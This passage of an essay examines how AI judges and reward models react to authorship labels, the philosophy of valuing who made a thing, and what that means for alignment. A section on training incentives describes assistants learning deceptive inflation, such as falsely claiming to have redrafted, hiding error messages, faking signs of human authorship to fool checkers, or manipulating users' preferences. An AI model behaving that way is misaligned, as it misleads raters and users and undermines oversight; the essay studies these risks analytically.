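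The original comparison was unfair because one label named a famous writer, so Haverals and Martin also tested "Human-authored" against "AI-authored", and "written by a human" against "written by an award-winning AI". The models' bias stayed about the same size. Only models took part in these follow-ups, so people's preference for human writing as such may be smaller than their 13.7-point bias, some of which may reflect respect for Queneau. In a second study, 14 models wrote all thirty styles and judged one another's work against Queneau's. Swapping the labels made a difference of 25.8 points, so the effect doesn't depend on GPT-4's writing. Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, also found a bias towards human authors when models judged literature.

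The judges were asked which passage fitted the style, and an authorship label is poor evidence of that. One style was a lipogram that avoided the letter "e". Wright's translation never uses the letter, while GPT-4's version uses it nine times. The models picked GPT-4's version 29% of the time when its label was true and 64% of the time when its label said a human wrote it. In explaining its choice, GPT-4o Mini wrote that the text had effectively omitted the letter. People picked GPT-4's version less often when it was labelled as human, 18% of the time compared with 39%, although only about thirty people judged the lipogram under each set of labels. The models were wrong about which letters were on the page, so their choices didn't reflect a preference for human work for its own sake.

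### Reasons that change sides

The models also had to explain each choice briefly. For the Cockney version, Wright spelled out the accent phonetically, while GPT-4 mostly wrote standard English with slang such as "geezer". The models picked GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs with true labels and in 35 of 39 with the labels swapped. Some explanations under the true labels praised Wright's commitment to the accent. After the swap, Claude Sonnet 4 called Wright's spelling "nearly incomprehensible", and other models described GPT-4's version as more natural.

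Haverals and Martin checked how common this was by comparing 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, the same model discussed the same two passages, once with true labels and once with swapped ones. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of pairs. When both explanations appealed to how well the passages followed the rules of the style, they favoured different passages about 30% of the time. The rate was similar for vocabulary and genre, but only 9% for clarity. Depending on the criterion, between 85% and 97% of these reversals favoured the passage labelled as human. Three language models coded the explanations, and at least two had to agree. Relying on them is a slight weakness in a study of how labels mislead language models.

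The models chose first and explained afterwards, so their explanations don't reveal what caused the choice. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges favoured answers labelled as human over answers labelled as AI, and put answers from an "unknown" source last, but almost never cited the source as a reason. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), swapping "human" and "AI" labels moved GPT-4o's choices by 4 percentage points on general questions and by 16 on creative writing. A developer who checked a judge for this bias by reading its explanations would probably miss it.

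AI judges also respond to facts about an author other than whether the author is human. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four models write statements on 24 controversial topics, then collected 192,000 assessments of them from the same models, according to the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*. When the prompt named no author, the models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. When it named a fictional author, agreement fell sharply, even though the text was identical. All four models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek, rated a text lower when the prompt attributed it to a person from China. Most also agreed slightly less with a text attributed to another AI.

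So a developer who used such judges to teach a reward model that human authorship matters could also teach it to penalise Chinese authors. People's judgements contain prejudices too. *Label Over Logic* (2026) found that information about a text's source biased people more than models when they were spotting fallacies.

### When nobody names the author

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, and had five models write alternatives. The same models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, with no authorship labels. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the GPT-4 description.

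| Item | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

The comparison with people helps check whether the models chose GPT-4's descriptions because they were better. If so, people should have chosen them about as often as the models did. For products, people mostly chose the human-written description. But the people were 13 research assistants, with only six for each kind of item, so the figures in the middle column are rough. When GPT-3.5 wrote the film summaries, people and models chose them equally often.

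Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data and found that models had similar tastes, with little sign that they favoured AI-written text because they recognised their own writing. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. After adjusting for how attractive each model's descriptions were and how selective each model was, he found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could be chance. An effect of 5 points would almost certainly have been detected. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, wrote that when text is unlabelled, the preference may not come from recognising AI authorship at all.

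*One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may also pick up the style of whichever models wrote their training data, and then reward text that resembles it. If so, a reward model could favour some authors over others because of their style, even if it receives no information about authorship. This might partly explain a finding in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) that reinforcement learning worked much less well when the reward model and the language model in training were built from different models. The study didn't test whether style was the reason.

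The results with and without labels are compatible because style and stated authorship are separate inputs. A model can favor machine-like prose and still score a text lower when told that a machine wrote it. The 89% preference for AI-written product descriptions corresponds to an advantage of about 2.1 in the Bradley-Terry score. If the label bonus of 0.72 from the Queneau experiment carried over to these descriptions, true labels would reduce that advantage to about 1.4, and the models would still choose the AI-written description 80% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the two numbers come from different texts and mostly different models. The preference for machine prose also varies with the kind of writing. Without labels, the models in the Queneau experiment showed no preference for GPT-4's versions.

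Given both tendencies, text written in a machine's style but attributed to a person would have the best chance of a high score.

### Newer models

The models in the Queneau experiment date from 2025 or earlier. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested three newer ones, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Popov asked them to score the writing in four of his own unpublished documents from 0 to 10, and changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_ChatGPT". Compared with his own name or no name, an AI's name lowered the average score by 0.09 with GPT and 0.20 with Gemini, but raised it by 0.12 with Claude. He then repeated the test with 90 texts that the three models had written. All three scored files with an AI's name lower than those with a person's name, by 0.11 to 0.13 points.

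A tenth of a point can matter because the models' scores for the same file hardly vary. About 95% of GPT's scores for Popov's own documents fell within roughly 0.3 points of its average for that file. With so little noise, a text with an advantage of 0.11 would outscore an equally good one about 70% of the time, which is no weaker than the effect in the Queneau experiment. Most pairs of texts aren't equally good, though, and then a tenth of a point would rarely change which one scores higher.

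The effects also varied widely between documents. Claude scored a short economics answer 0.75 higher when it carried Claude's name than when it carried rivals' names, but scored a book extract 0.56 lower. For the AI-written texts, about 18% of the variation due to labels in Claude's scores was consistent across texts, compared with about 63% for the other two models. A developer who measured the label effect on one kind of document could easily be wrong about even the direction of the effect on another kind.

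Newer models can also often tell who wrote an unlabelled text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This might explain Popov's mixed results with his own documents, since a model that can tell a person wrote the piece on Welsh chess might discount a filename attributing it to ChatGPT. But Desai and colleagues asked the models directly who had written each text, and a model that can answer correctly doesn't necessarily use that information when it scores the writing.

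Removing the labels therefore doesn't make a comparison blind for a model of this kind, just as it doesn't for people who try to guess who made unlabelled pictures.

### A preference or a verbal habit

A reward model that gives a higher score for the words "written by a human" might represent what people want, or it might have learned only that the phrase tends to appear near praise. Either would raise the score of the friend's poem. Haverals and Martin suggest, but didn't test, that models learned the bias partly from training on human preferences, which rewards deference to human judgement, and partly from texts in which "AI" appears alongside criticism.

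Some of the evidence suggests that judges react to the wording of a label out of habit. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, judges ranked "unknown" below "AI". A judge that preferred human work should rank "unknown" between "human" and "AI", because an unknown author might be human. The lipogram result is also hard to explain as a preference, because liking human writing doesn't usually make people miscount its letters. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) raises a similar doubt about trust. Models' responses to descriptions of a person's competence and integrity fit textbook accounts of trust more closely than people's responses do, which may mean that models map words to verdicts without forming anything like a belief about the person.

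The bias in the Queneau experiment persisted through several changes of wording, so it wasn't a response to one particular phrase. But every wording had "human" in one label and "AI" in the other, so the bias could still be a response to those two words.

Better tests would separate the words from the fact. A researcher could attach statements like these to the same poem:

| Statement about the poem | If the score follows who composed it | If the score follows the wording |
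|---|---|---|
| "My sister made this up on the train." | Credit for a human author | Little change, as the usual label is missing |
| "My friend copied this out by hand from a chatbot's reply." | No credit for composing it | Credit for "friend" and "by hand" |
| "Human-written (we chose this label by tossing a coin)." | No credit beyond a guess from the text | The usual credit |

The same method would work for effort. For example, "She wrote it in one go and then spent 18 hours choosing the font" mentions 18 hours of work, but on the font rather than the writing.

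Another test would keep the "AI" label and change the question. A judge should ignore the label when asked which passage avoids the letter "e", but give it considerable weight when asked which poem the person turning forty would rather receive from a friend. If the label shifted a model's judgments by the same amount on both questions, the model would be applying one discount to everything labeled "AI" rather than representing a preference about the poem's history.

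The size of the response also matters. People seem to care more about who wrote a poem than about who designed a game, and American and Indian participants valued a celebrity's sweater differently. A model that had learned these preferences should reproduce such differences in cases missing from its training data. A fixed bonus would at best get the average right, and the Queneau experiment suggests that it may get even the average wrong.

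Researchers would need to run all these tests on people too. Some people would presumably also give credit for a label they knew came from a coin toss, and a model that copied them would be accurately predicting a human mistake. Passing the tests wouldn't show that the model values human authorship in any deeper sense, but that hardly matters for a reward model, which is meant to predict what people prefer. A more important limitation is that even a model that passed would be responding to a statement about the poem's history, and that statement can be false.

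### What training does with a visible sign

Raters usually see only the result and whatever the AI system tells them about how it got there. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that raters guess what they can't see from what they can, and then judge the whole. Training on those judgements favours behaviour that looks good to raters, which may not be the behaviour that is best for them. Lang and colleagues prove that if the resulting system falls short of the best one available, it must differ from that one by making raters overestimate how well it did (deceptive inflation), by giving something up to stop raters underestimating it (overjustification), or both. In one of their examples, an agent that installs software learns to hide the error messages.

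Suppose a customer wants a wedding speech. A real second draft would be worth 2 points to her, and a paragraph about the drafting process would take away 0.5 because it is tedious. Without the paragraph, raters think there is an even chance that a second draft was written, so they give 1 point for it. With the paragraph, they believe there was one and give 2 points, minus 0.5 for the tedium.

| What the assistant does | Real value | Value as raters see it |
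|---|---|---|
| Redrafts and doesn't mention it | 2 | 1 |
| Redrafts and describes it | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Describes redrafting but doesn't do it | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

The customer's best option ties for the lowest score. Training favours the two options with the paragraph equally, though one is honest and the other false. If redrafting takes extra computation, or sometimes makes a speech worse, training favours the false one. Raters might eventually learn to ignore such paragraphs, but a reward model trained on their earlier judgements would keep rewarding them until someone retrained it.

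Length and technical language can also make an answer look as if it took more effort. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, list formatting or jargon, and measured how far the preferences of trained models diverged from people's. The models tended to overvalue these features, so a system trained on their preferences would be rewarded for adding more length, lists or jargon. The study didn't test whether perceived effort explained this bias, and a long answer may simply look more complete.

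People sometimes prefer a slow travel site that shows its searching to an instant one, so a chatbot's displayed reasoning deserves the same suspicion. To test this, a developer could show raters the same answer after a wait of 2 or 20 seconds, with a short or long display of reasoning. If the longer wait or display raised ratings, training on those ratings would reward padding. Unlike the travel site, a language model writes the display itself, so training can change it directly.

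Signs of human origin are just as easy to produce. A model trained to score well with judges that favour human authors could learn to mention a childhood kitchen or leave in a harmless spelling mistake. Adding a frontier model's check for human authorship to the reward would not reliably prevent this, because training would push the writing towards whatever the checker mistakes for a person's. Frontier models are now very good at recognising ordinary AI text, but that is weak evidence that they can recognise text optimised to fool them.

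One way to avoid these incentives is to remove the influence of provenance. Popov suggests scrambling any information attached to a file before a model assesses it, and UZH recommends running each evaluation both with and without the source. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It looks for features that predict human judgements in a dataset of 317 million, including book deals, literary awards and votes on jokes, and treats a feature as spurious if it reflects something outside the text, such as the time of day when someone posted it. By that standard, a writer's identity would presumably be spurious too. This is sensible for measuring how good a story is, but if readers voted for a story partly because a particular person wrote it, the method would discard that part of their preference as an error.

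### What a certificate can establish

The alternative is to keep provenance in the reward but take it from a record that the language model can't write. Several kinds of record exist, but they prove less than their names suggest.

Content credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record to a file, stating which device or program made the file and how it was later edited. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. But the signature doesn't prove that the record is true. A camera can sign a genuine photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated picture, and a signed document is no better than a keystroke log at showing who composed the words. People can also strip the record from a file, or lose it by copying the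 words into a message, so a missing record is weak evidence about the content's origin.

Human-authorship certificates rely mainly on the author's word. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, lets authors put a "Human Authored" mark on a book if they declare that a person wrote it, though it allows minor uses of AI such as checking spelling. The guild doesn't watch them write, but the declaration is still useful because it gives readers someone to hold responsible if it is false.

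Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI-generated output to carry a machine-readable mark since 2026, as Popov notes. This duty falls on the companies that provide the AI systems, but the Act exempts systems that only help with standard editing. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must also disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act does not require disclosure from someone who sends a friend a birthday poem written by a chatbot and presents it as their own.

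A mark on machine output can show that a text came from a machine, but a text without one may still be machine-written. Suppose half of all poems come from machines and 80% of those still carry a readable mark when they reach a reader. Of every 100 poems, 60 have no mark, and 10 of those are by machines. The probability that an unmarked poem is human would then be about 83%, up from 50% before anyone checked. A reward model could use that number, but if it gave every unmarked poem full credit, it would credit one machine poem for every five human ones. Poems are also hard to mark, because hidden data in a file disappears when someone retypes the words, and a watermark made of slight patterns in word choice needs more words than a short poem has.

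The records also oversimplify authorship. Desai and colleagues distinguish a text's ideas from its prose, since a person can write up an AI's ideas and vice versa. When people had written up an AI's ideas in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to an AI 98% of the time, while Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time. If the friend had asked a chatbot for the theme and the closing joke and then written every line personally, "human-written" would be true, but the person turning forty might still feel slightly misled.

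Effort is the hardest to certify. A signed editing history can show that a document was open for 18 hours, but not that anyone was thinking about it. Even an accurate count of working hours wouldn't measure difficulty, which depends on the writer. If readers paid more for certified hours, writers would also have a reason to leave documents open when they weren't working. The person turning forty may have better evidence than any of these records, having heard the friend complain all week about how hard it was to find a rhyme.

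## Whether such preferences are mistakes, and whether an AI should serve them

A perfect certificate would tell an AI system who wrote the birthday poem, but not whether it should take any notice. Perhaps preferring the friend's copy is a mistake, like paying extra for a brand of aspirin when the cheap one has the same ingredients. An assistant might then do better to point out the mistake than to act on it. The case for correcting the preference runs roughly as follows:

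1. The two poems are alike in everything that anyone can experience.
2. A difference that can't affect anyone's experience can't make one thing more valuable than another.
3. So anyone who prefers the friend's copy is making a mistake.
4. An AI system should serve the preferences people would have without their mistakes.

If this is right, the two poems are worth the same, and a reward model that receives only the text is not defective for giving them the same score.

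### What the reader experiences

The first premise is easier to defend for text than for almost anything else, because copies of a text are exactly alike.

The main objection is that what people know affects what they experience. Readers felt less present in a story when they thought ChatGPT had written it, and a poem may move someone more if they know a friend wrote it.

A defender of the premise can answer by keeping the reader's beliefs the same. Suppose the machine's poem arrives with a note saying that the friend wrote it, and the person turning forty believes the note and never learns the truth. The experience is then the same as if the friend had written the poem. But together with the second premise, this answer implies that the false note does the reader no harm, and that an assistant could satisfy every preference about provenance by lying well enough. Someone who accepts both premises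 can still object that lies tend to come out. But then the harm to the reader depends entirely on the risk of discovery, and many people would want to say that the reader had already lost something.

### Value that nobody feels

The second premise is quite plausible. If a painting sits in a sealed vault and nobody will ever see it or think about it again, it is hard to say who benefits from its being genuine. Defenders of the premise can also explain why people feel otherwise. A thing's origin usually affects someone's experience eventually, so people get into the habit of caring about it, and they keep caring about it even in examples that philosophers have designed so that it affects no one's experience.

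The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain could feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing they were in the tank. Nozick thought people would have good reason not to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and not just feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people didn't make up. Similarly, the person turning forty wants a friend who actually spent a week of evenings on a poem, and not just the feeling of having such a friend.

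People may refuse the machine simply because they don't want to give up the life they have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their life outside, nearly half said they would stay. So people's reluctance to plug in probably comes partly from attachment to what is familiar. This doesn't show that experience is all that matters, because the other half would have given up the only life they knew for one they had heard nothing about, though some of them may just have been curious.

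Nozick's example is about what makes a life go well. Arguing that the friend's poem is valuable as an object also requires the idea that a thing can be valuable because of its relations to other things.

### The pen, the dress and the coat

Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separates two questions that philosophers had often treated as one. One is whether a thing is good as an end or only as a means. The other is whether its goodness depends on anything outside it. Her example is a mink coat. Its value depends on its usefulness, since nobody would want one if people didn't feel the cold. But people who want a mink coat won't exchange it for a plastic parka that keeps them warmer, so they don't value it only as a means.

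Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, argued that even a thing's past usefulness might give it value as an end. His example was the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan suggested that the world is richer for the pen's continued existence. An identical pen from the same shop would write just as well but wouldn't have this value.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They argue that people may have come to value the dress because they wanted a connection with her, without valuing it only as a means to that connection. They compare the dress with a wilderness that people value for being untouched, even if they can never go there.

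These examples rely on intuition, and someone who sees nothing special in the friend's poem may see nothing special in the pen either. The experiments on originals and copies show that many people share the intuition, but they don't show that it is correct. Diana's dress is a slightly weak example because some of its appeal may come from a doubtful belief in contagion. The pen seems better because its importance comes from a public event.

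Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also criticise Korsgaard for confusing the features that make a thing valuable with the source of its value. In chess, a move is legal because of where the pieces stand, but the rules that make it legal come from people. Similarly, people's desires might be the source of all value even if all they desire in a vase is its shape. One could therefore defend the friend's poem by saying that the friend's authorship makes it valuable, or by saying that the reader's wanting it does, so the reader can't be wrong to want it. The second defence is too easy, because it would also vindicate someone who didn't want to read poems by foreigners.

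Tucker argues in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that none of the three objects can have final value, even on the definitions used by people who think they do. On one definition, a thing has final value only if it doesn't get its value from the value of something else. But the pen matters because it was useful, and it was useful because ending slavery was good. The dress matters because of Diana's life, and its value would be different if she had been a villain. Tucker finds the same problem with two other definitions and concludes that the objects have sentimental value instead.

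By this reasoning, the friend's poem has no final value either, because its value comes from the friendship. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, tries to leave room for the opposite view. People treasure a family heirloom because of the relative it came from, but they don't cherish a digital photograph in the same way, even if both remind them of that relative. Tenen proposes that someone values a thing for the sake of something else when their reasons for valuing it depend on wanting it to contribute to that other thing. A thing can then have final value even if that value comes from something else.

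The outcome of this dispute has limited bearing on the argument about correction. If Tucker is right, the friend's poem has sentimental value that an identical text from a machine lacks. On either view, two poems that look the same on the page can differ in value, which the second premise rules out.

In one of Tenen's examples, Candace loses a ring that her partner got from a grandmother. She cares about the ring only for her partner's sake, yet no replacement will do, because only that ring makes her partner feel connected with the past. An AI assistant is in much the same position. It only has to recognise that the owner of the friend's poem values it for its own sake and that a copy won't do. It doesn't have to value the poem that way itself, or settle whether anyone should.

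### Objects or states of affairs

Many philosophers believe that only states of affairs can be valuable for their own sake, so the valuable thing would be the fact that Diana's dress exists, not the dress itself. This view is attractive partly because preferences seem to be about states. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange prefers having or eating the apple. So if being valuable means being worth preferring, only states can be valuable.

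Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, who think the state gets its value from the object, reply that preferring isn't the only sensible response to value. People can also cherish a dress or protect a wilderness, and these attitudes are directed at things. They add that it is hard to say whether the valuable state is supposed to be that the dress exists, that it goes on existing, or that nobody deliberately destroys it.

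A reward function can only score what happens, so its designer has to choose which outcomes to score, whatever philosophers decide. Rewarding an assistant for every poem by a friend of the user would give it a reason to pester those friends for more. Penalizing it for deleting such a poem would make it careful when tidying the user's files, which is much closer to what most owners of such poems want.

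### Where the mistakes are

Someone could accept the first two premises and still reject the third. A person may have a favourite among six identical mugs without believing it is better than the others. Preferring one of two equally valuable things is a mistake only if the preference rests on a false belief.

The best defence of the third premise is that these preferences often involve false beliefs. People who folded their own paper cranes wrongly expected strangers to value the cranes nearly as highly as they did. Readers who assume a poem is good because it took many hours to write are sometimes wrong. These findings support correcting the beliefs, but they don't show what people will want afterwards. Someone who prefers a natural product to a chemically identical artificial one may have no false belief left to correct.

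Each reason for caring about a thing's history can go wrong in its own way:

| Why the person cares | How the preference could be mistaken | What an assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| It is a sign of quality | The sign is unreliable, or better evidence is available | Provide the better evidence |
| Knowing it changes the experience | They are wrong about how it will affect them | Suggest a trial, without lying about the history |
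| It sets them above people who go without | Nobody else wants the thing | Tell them, though the wish raises a moral question too |
| They value it for its own sake | The history is false | Check the history |

Someone who values a poem for its own sake because a friend wrote it can still be mistaken about who wrote it. If the friend copied it from a magazine, the assistant can serve the preference by saying so.

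### Effort already spent

Preferences about effort are especially likely to seem mistaken, because valuing a thing for the work behind it looks like the sunk cost fallacy. Whether it is that fallacy depends on how the person values the work.

People can value a process in at least three ways. They can value it for what it produces or indicates, as when the week of evenings a friend spent on a poem suggests that the poem is better. They can value it as good in itself, since spending those evenings was kind even if the poem got lost in the post. Or they can value the result differently because of the process, as when the poem is worth keeping because the friend spent a week on it.

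Only the third way gives the person turning forty a reason to keep this particular copy of the poem rather than the other. The second way doesn't, because the friend's kindness has already happened and burning the page won't undo it. Valuing a result in the third way can violate Sandbu's condition of process-separability.

The same difference helps to show when attention to sunk costs is a fallacy. A cost is sunk if nothing a person does now can recover it, and economists usually advise ignoring such costs because they are the same whatever happens next. Suppose the novelist has worked on her book for six years, and that finishing it would be worth 4 to her while spending the time on a new project would be worth 6. If she values her six years of work as good in themselves, they add the same amount to both options, so she should start the new project, and finishing the book because of those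 years would be a fallacy.

But suppose she also cares about completing what she began, and this adds 3 to the value of finishing. Finishing is then worth 7, and she should carry on. Her reason is that she would be completing six years of her own work, not that she would get those years back. A stranger who inherited the same unfinished manuscript wouldn't have this reason to finish it.

Anyone who keeps spending money on a failing project could offer the same excuse. One way to test it is to look at costs that contributed nothing to the work. Suppose the novelist once spent £2,000 on a writing retreat and didn't write a word there. If remembering the £2,000 makes her more determined to finish, she is committing the sunk-cost fallacy, because the retreat added nothing to the novel. She probably isn't committing it if only the chapters she wrote make her want to go on.

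Recipients of gifts can commit the sunk cost fallacy too. Someone who keeps an ugly vase because a cousin spent a month on it may treasure what the cousin did, or may feel guilty about wasting that work. An assistant helping to clear out the cupboard can't tell from the vase which reason applies, and advice to ignore sunk costs would be bad if the person treasures the cousin's effort.

### Wanting others to go without

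Wanting other people to go without should be considered separately, because satisfying that preference can leave them worse off. The economist John Harsanyi believed that social decisions should follow people's preferences, but in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he argued for excluding antisocial ones such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarians count people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

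The exclusion matters because of another of Harsanyi's results. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how alignment researchers use it. If everyone's preferences and the AI system's satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal.

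We can add up everyone's utility with equal weight in Imas and Madarász's model, in which owners enjoy other people's unmet desire. Four people each own a print that is worth 4 to them in itself, and a fifth person, who has none, values it at 10. If α is 0.5, each owner gets an extra 3 from the fifth person's unmet desire. The system could give the fifth person a copy at no cost.

| | Fifth person goes without | Fifth person gets a copy |
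|---|---|---|
| All preferences count | 4 × 7 = 28 | 4 × 4 + 10 = 26 |
| Enjoyment of others' unmet desire doesn't count | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 4 + 10 = 26 |

If all preferences count, the system should refuse to give the copy. With only one owner, giving it raises the total from 7 to 14, so the problem appears only when enough owners share in the enjoyment. It could be severe for files that are free to copy and have thousands of owners.

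It isn't obvious that this enjoyment belongs on Harsanyi's list. The participants who paid more for a T-shirt when others couldn't have one showed no sign of being unusually selfish, and they took nothing from anybody. People also accept many wishes that require someone else to lose, such as a runner's wish to win a race. But a runner usually wants to win by running faster, and would be disappointed to win because the others had flu. The T-shirt buyers had no such achievement to be proud of, since a die roll had excluded the others.

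Harsanyi's reasoning seems to cover this case even if his list of nasty feelings doesn't. The print owners may bear the fifth person no ill will, but goodwill towards the owners gives nobody a reason to withhold a free copy from that person. So a designer could reasonably leave the extra 3 out of the sum. An AI system planning a sale would then count the loss to buyers it turned away at random, but not the pleasure their exclusion gave to everyone else. It could still help people buy rare prints.

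A broader rule would count only preferences about a person's own welfare. It would be simpler to apply but would also discard an owner's wish for everybody to have a copy.

### What remains of scarcity

Bradford argues in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons* that being one of a kind adds no value in itself, though rarity may still seem to be worth something even without the pleasure of exclusion. A toothbrush that leaves the factory curled like a corkscrew is unique but not precious. Her opponents say that uniqueness adds value only to things that are already valuable. Bradford replies that this would give us some reason to destroy all but one of the roughly 650 surviving Stradivarius violins, since the last one would then be unique.

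Bradford's opponents could say that this reason exists but is tiny compared with the loss of the other violins. She answers that a tiny increase in value can't explain why people would go to far greater lengths to protect the last Stradivarius than they do to protect any one of the 650.

She attributes the difference to irreplaceability. A piano that belonged to the late Glenn Gould has a property that no new piano can acquire. When a thing is good because of properties like this, nothing can fully replace it, and the reasons to protect each such thing grow stronger as fewer remain. If only one violin were left, it would deserve more care than a violin does now, without being a better violin.

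The friend's poem is irreplaceable in this sense, because nothing made later can be what the friend wrote for that fortieth birthday. Nobody has to go without for this to be true. On Bradford's account, irreplaceability gives an assistant a reason to help a collector find a safe place for a rare print, but it counts against helping him buy up the other copies to burn them. The only reason to help with that would be the pleasure of exclusion or the resale price.

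An AI can protect the value that remains once mistaken preferences are set aside, but it can't create that value. A model can produce any number of unusual poems, but people have no reason to want a poem just because it is unusual.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake

The fourth premise sounds hard to deny. Someone who asks for a glass of water doesn't want it from a contaminated tap, whatever they say about the tap. Harsanyi made this part of his theory by counting only people's true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept, as a partial solution, that an AI system could aim at what people would want if they were better informed.

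The difficulty is deciding which facts are relevant. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that any method of correcting preferences needs a standard for what counts as full information or a distorting influence, and that the preferences themselves don't supply one. Someone who accepts the second premise will see the poet's name as a distraction that a careful chooser would ignore, while someone who rejects it will think a chooser who doesn't know the name is missing an important fact. So the fourth premise can't help settle whether preferring the friend's poem is a mistake, because applying it requires first deciding, on other grounds, whether authorship matters.

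Companies that sell language models would also find it convenient if a preference for human work turned out to be a bias, since their models can't satisfy that preference by writing. An assistant trained on users' satisfaction might learn to talk people out of it, because a user who no longer cares who wrote a poem is easier to please. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system optimising for someone's current preferences may shift or manipulate them. It would be safer for the assistant to correct factual errors that matter to the choice, then follow whatever preference the person still has.

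### Alternatives to preferences

Some alignment researchers think it is a mistake to treat preferences as the target at all. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. Only 3% described values in what Smart and colleagues call a "thick" way, as part of the social life of the people who hold them.

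Some of this is unsurprising given the sample. Smart and colleagues started with papers that cited four influential works, three of which were about training on human feedback or preferences. The papers date from 2016 to 2024. The 3% is a rough figure because the readers agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper's account was thick or thin. They agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles.

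Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their role, which the people affected would negotiate. They think reward models already do something like this under another name, because raters usually judge how well a response follows instructions, or whether it is harmful, rather than report what they would most like to have. On this view, a reward model that gives both birthday poems the same score may be working correctly, because it is meant to assess the poems as replies rather than as presents.

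The proposal demands more of a general assistant, whose role is to be a good assistant. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, pays attention to the values behind a request and respects other people. It would give the woman with the Saturday crossword a hint, or ask whether she wanted one. If someone asked for a poem to pass off as their own, it might offer to help them write it, since the recipient also has an interest in the matter.

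Negotiated norms can also take account of a thing's moral history, which most users might ignore. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most people would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories. Adding up their preferences favours the model, but the copyright holders could reasonably object, and a fair procedure might give them a veto. Artists could make a similar complaint about image generators that imitate their styles.

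The weak point is getting people to agree. Poets, publishers and people who need a birthday poem in a hurry may want very different things from a writing assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that where a system hardly affects anyone else, people can each use one that suits them. That works for a poem somebody keeps private, but less well if so many people send machine-written poems as their own that nobody trusts that the poem in a birthday card is the sender's work.

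Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent values with more structure than a ranking or a sentence in a prompt. A ranking can't distinguish a considered value from an addiction or a fad, and a sentence such as "be helpful" doesn't settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. One method they describe uses a language model to interview people about difficult choices and records what they pay attention to when choosing. A criterion counts as a value only if it isn't merely a means to something else.

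Someone who told the interviewer that they preferred handmade presents might add that they look for signs that a person took trouble over them. Another might say that handmade things sell for more. The method would keep the first criterion as a value and drop the second. This would improve on a reward model that learned only that both people chose the handmade vase. But the method would also drop the view that long hours indicate good workmanship, and a person who holds that view still needs an assistant that can find them a well-made vase. The method could also keep the wish to own what others can't have, if somebody sincerely thought it part of living well, so it would need a further test, such as whether they could justify the wish to the people who go without.

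Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical. A better account of values also would not make up for missing facts about how a thing was made.

### Judging blind

All these proposals would let an AI system consider who made a thing, at least sometimes. The opposite policy, hiding the maker's identity from judges, has a good record. In *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse studied American orchestras that used screens to hide musicians from the jury at auditions. They estimated that the screen raised women's chances of getting through certain preliminary rounds by 50%, although some of their estimates were imprecise and one showed the opposite effect.

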